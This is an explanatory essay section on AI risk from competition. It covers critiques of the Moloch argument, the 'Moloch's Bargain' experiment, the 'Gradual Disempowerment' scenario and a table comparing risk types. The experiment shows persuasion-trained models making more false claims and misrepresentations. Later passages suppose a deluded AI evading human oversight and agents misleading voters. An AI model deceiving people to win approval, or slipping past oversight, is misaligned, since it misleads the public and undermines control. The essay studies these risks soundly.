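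The outcome therefore depends on who has the advantage, and Alexander's critics doubt that the ruthless must have it. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the gloomy conclusion weakens if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. In the model, a few customers refusing to buy from ruthless firms might be enough to remove those firms' advantage. Similarly, a comment in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* argues that when a society can no longer become more competitive without giving up something it values, it could sacrifice either one for the other, and the trade-off alone doesn't determine which.

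*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train AI to win customers, votes and attention. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between each pair of texts, and training reinforced the version most of them preferred. In the method shown here, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. Another model then checked the texts for problems.

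| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| False claims on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

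Most problems became more common even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But most of the changes are small, and Llama made false claims on social media less often after training. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding persuasion can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that competition always does so or that dishonesty will keep increasing.

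Saying that a market "optimises" for profit does not make the danger from competition another case of a maximiser. The word is accurate for El and Zou's experiment, where a training algorithm applied optimisation pressure to the models, but for the firms in the growth example it only renames the difference in growth rates. It can also mislead. An optimiser maximising the number of rats would stop them from eating all the food, but selection has no foresight, so the rats may starve. An optimiser would also look for a way around a fine, whereas in the growth example a fine only slows the growth of the ruthless firms. Real firms do lobby against fines, but their managers do that planning, not the market. Alexander himself writes that imagining such a system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is.

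### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious version of the argument from competition. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't, and a state that gets its money from taxing AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. People might try to protect themselves by voting, but companies that profit from the change could use their wealth to influence the vote.

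Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing influence relative to AI and becoming unable to meet basic needs. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 30 years they are 81% richer, but their share has fallen to

(1.02 / 1.20)³⁰ = 0.8%.

Almost all spending would then serve something other than human wants, even though life might seem better than ever. If AI also competed for land and energy, and this raised the price of necessities by 5% a year, people could eventually buy only 42% as much of them as at the start. Kulveit and colleagues think this competition could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy to live.

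People could break this long chain of events at several points. They might own shares in AI companies, tax them, or reserve land for human use while they still had the votes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That is a large assumption if millions of voters are losing their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues' main point doesn't depend on an exact path. Workers have often won rights by withholding their labour, and that won't work if nobody needs their labour.

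### Speed, scale and recovery

These dangers differ from the maximiser scenario in how fast they would develop and in how easily people could recover.

| Danger | Likely speed | Likely scale | Chance of recovery | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked maximiser | Fast once it can win | Everyone | Almost none after it wins | Limit its goals and its power, or don't build it |
| Blunder by a capable system | Minutes to weeks | One system and whatever depends on it | Usually good | Backups, testing in groups, clear responsibility |
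| Odd belief or unstable character | Hours to months | Many copies, if they share the cause | Good if people catch it early | Character training, early warnings, limited access |
| Unseen mistake | Up to decades | Everywhere people use the product | Worse the longer it stays hidden | Independent checks, slower release |
| Competition and lost influence | Years to decades | Whole societies | Worse as people lose bargaining power | Law, taxes, shared ownership, agreements between countries |

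It is very hard to kill everyone by accident. A system's mistake might destroy a power grid or even start a war, but survivors could rebuild, and a merely confused system would have no reason to hunt for them. A maximiser that needed their land would continue until none were left. Extinction without a maximiser therefore requires something that persists or spreads by itself, such as an engineered disease.

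A model that maximises nothing could still be dangerous if it held an odd belief for long enough and had the means to act on it. An AI that believed it had to exterminate humanity to win a game would be about as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. This is the quickest of these routes to extinction, but the model would have to stay both competent and deluded throughout a long plan, and escape the notice of people and other AI systems. Ordinary instability is more likely to end in fraud, sabotage or a serious accident than in extinction.

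An unseen mistake could lead to extinction if it gave many people a weapon like the garage bomb but far deadlier, or if it left people unable to stop some other danger. Competition could lead to extinction only if it kept pushing people aside after they had become too weak to resist. In both cases, a permanent loss of human influence seems more likely than extinction, because neither process requires everyone to die. Kulveit and colleagues would still call such a loss an existential catastrophe, since people would never again decide their own future.

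Making each AI obedient does the least to reduce the dangers of competition, because obedient agents would still follow their owners' instructions, including those to cut wages, mislead voters or replace the remaining human managers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as unintentional and without a single defining event. It places much of the remedy outside the AI itself, in managing how societies adopt AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.
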